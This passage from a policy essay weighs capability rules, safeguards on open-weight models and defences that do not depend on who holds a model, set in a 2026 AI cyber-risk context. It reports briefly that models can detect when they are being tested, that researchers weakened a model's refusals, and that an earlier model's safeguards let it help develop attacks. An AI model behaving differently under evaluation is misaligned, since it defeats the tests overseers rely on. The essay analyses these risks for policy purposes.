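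Capability rules target dangerous abilities directly, but they need reliable tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Testing every model would also burden small developers, whom compute thresholds spare. A combined rule could exempt models below a low compute threshold, which are almost certainly harmless, and base the serious duties for other models on test results.

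Commey also argues that two equally capable models may call for different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them. Withholding a model as good as GLM-5.3 would have protected people in July, but by October it would mostly have inconvenienced legitimate users. A rule that orders developers to withhold any model above a fixed capability level would therefore need regular updating.

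### Safeguards in open models

Most safeguards work by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. With a closed model, the developer can also watch for misuse and cut off accounts. With an open model, users can change the weights, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce a guardrail after that. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. CAISI found that the safeguards on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop attacks even without such changes.

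Removable safeguards may still be worth having. Skilled attackers will remove them, but some casual attackers won't know how or won't bother, and those are the people an open release helps most. In Commey's model, safeguards are worthwhile if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause defenders.

A developer could also filter material on cyberattacks out of its training data, to make an open model less able to hack and not just less willing. This would probably work only partly, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs in software will also be fairly good at finding bugs to exploit. Filtering may work better for skills that depend on specialised facts, such as some of those needed to make biological weapons. In either case, someone with enough data and compute could train the missing knowledge back in.

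### Defences that work whoever holds the model

Some defences don't depend on controlling models. Once an organisation has moved to post-quantum encryption, the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found no longer threaten its new messages, even if another lab or government finds them too. Faster updates make browsers safer against attackers, whether they use open models, closed models or no model. Screening DNA orders also works regardless of how a customer learned what to order.

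The leading labs say they want to use their head start to strengthen cyber defenses. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an August letter urged companies to act during "the defenders' window". The labs also sell the models that create much of the urgency, so they have a strong reason to prefer this remedy to limits on their own work. Their advice may still be right, but their role in creating the urgency raises the question of who should pay for the defenses.

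Cryptographers have prepared better than most. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that they expect algorithms to fail eventually and plan replacements in advance. When Anthropic found a separate result in November that bears on the new standards, it first showed the work privately to several cryptographers. A review group then found no practical break in any standard in use and advised everyone to keep switching to the new ones.

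Ordinary software has no such replacement, so people have to fix its flaws one at a time. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-generated reports of flaws, ranks them and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Open-source maintainers had lacked this kind of help. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws.
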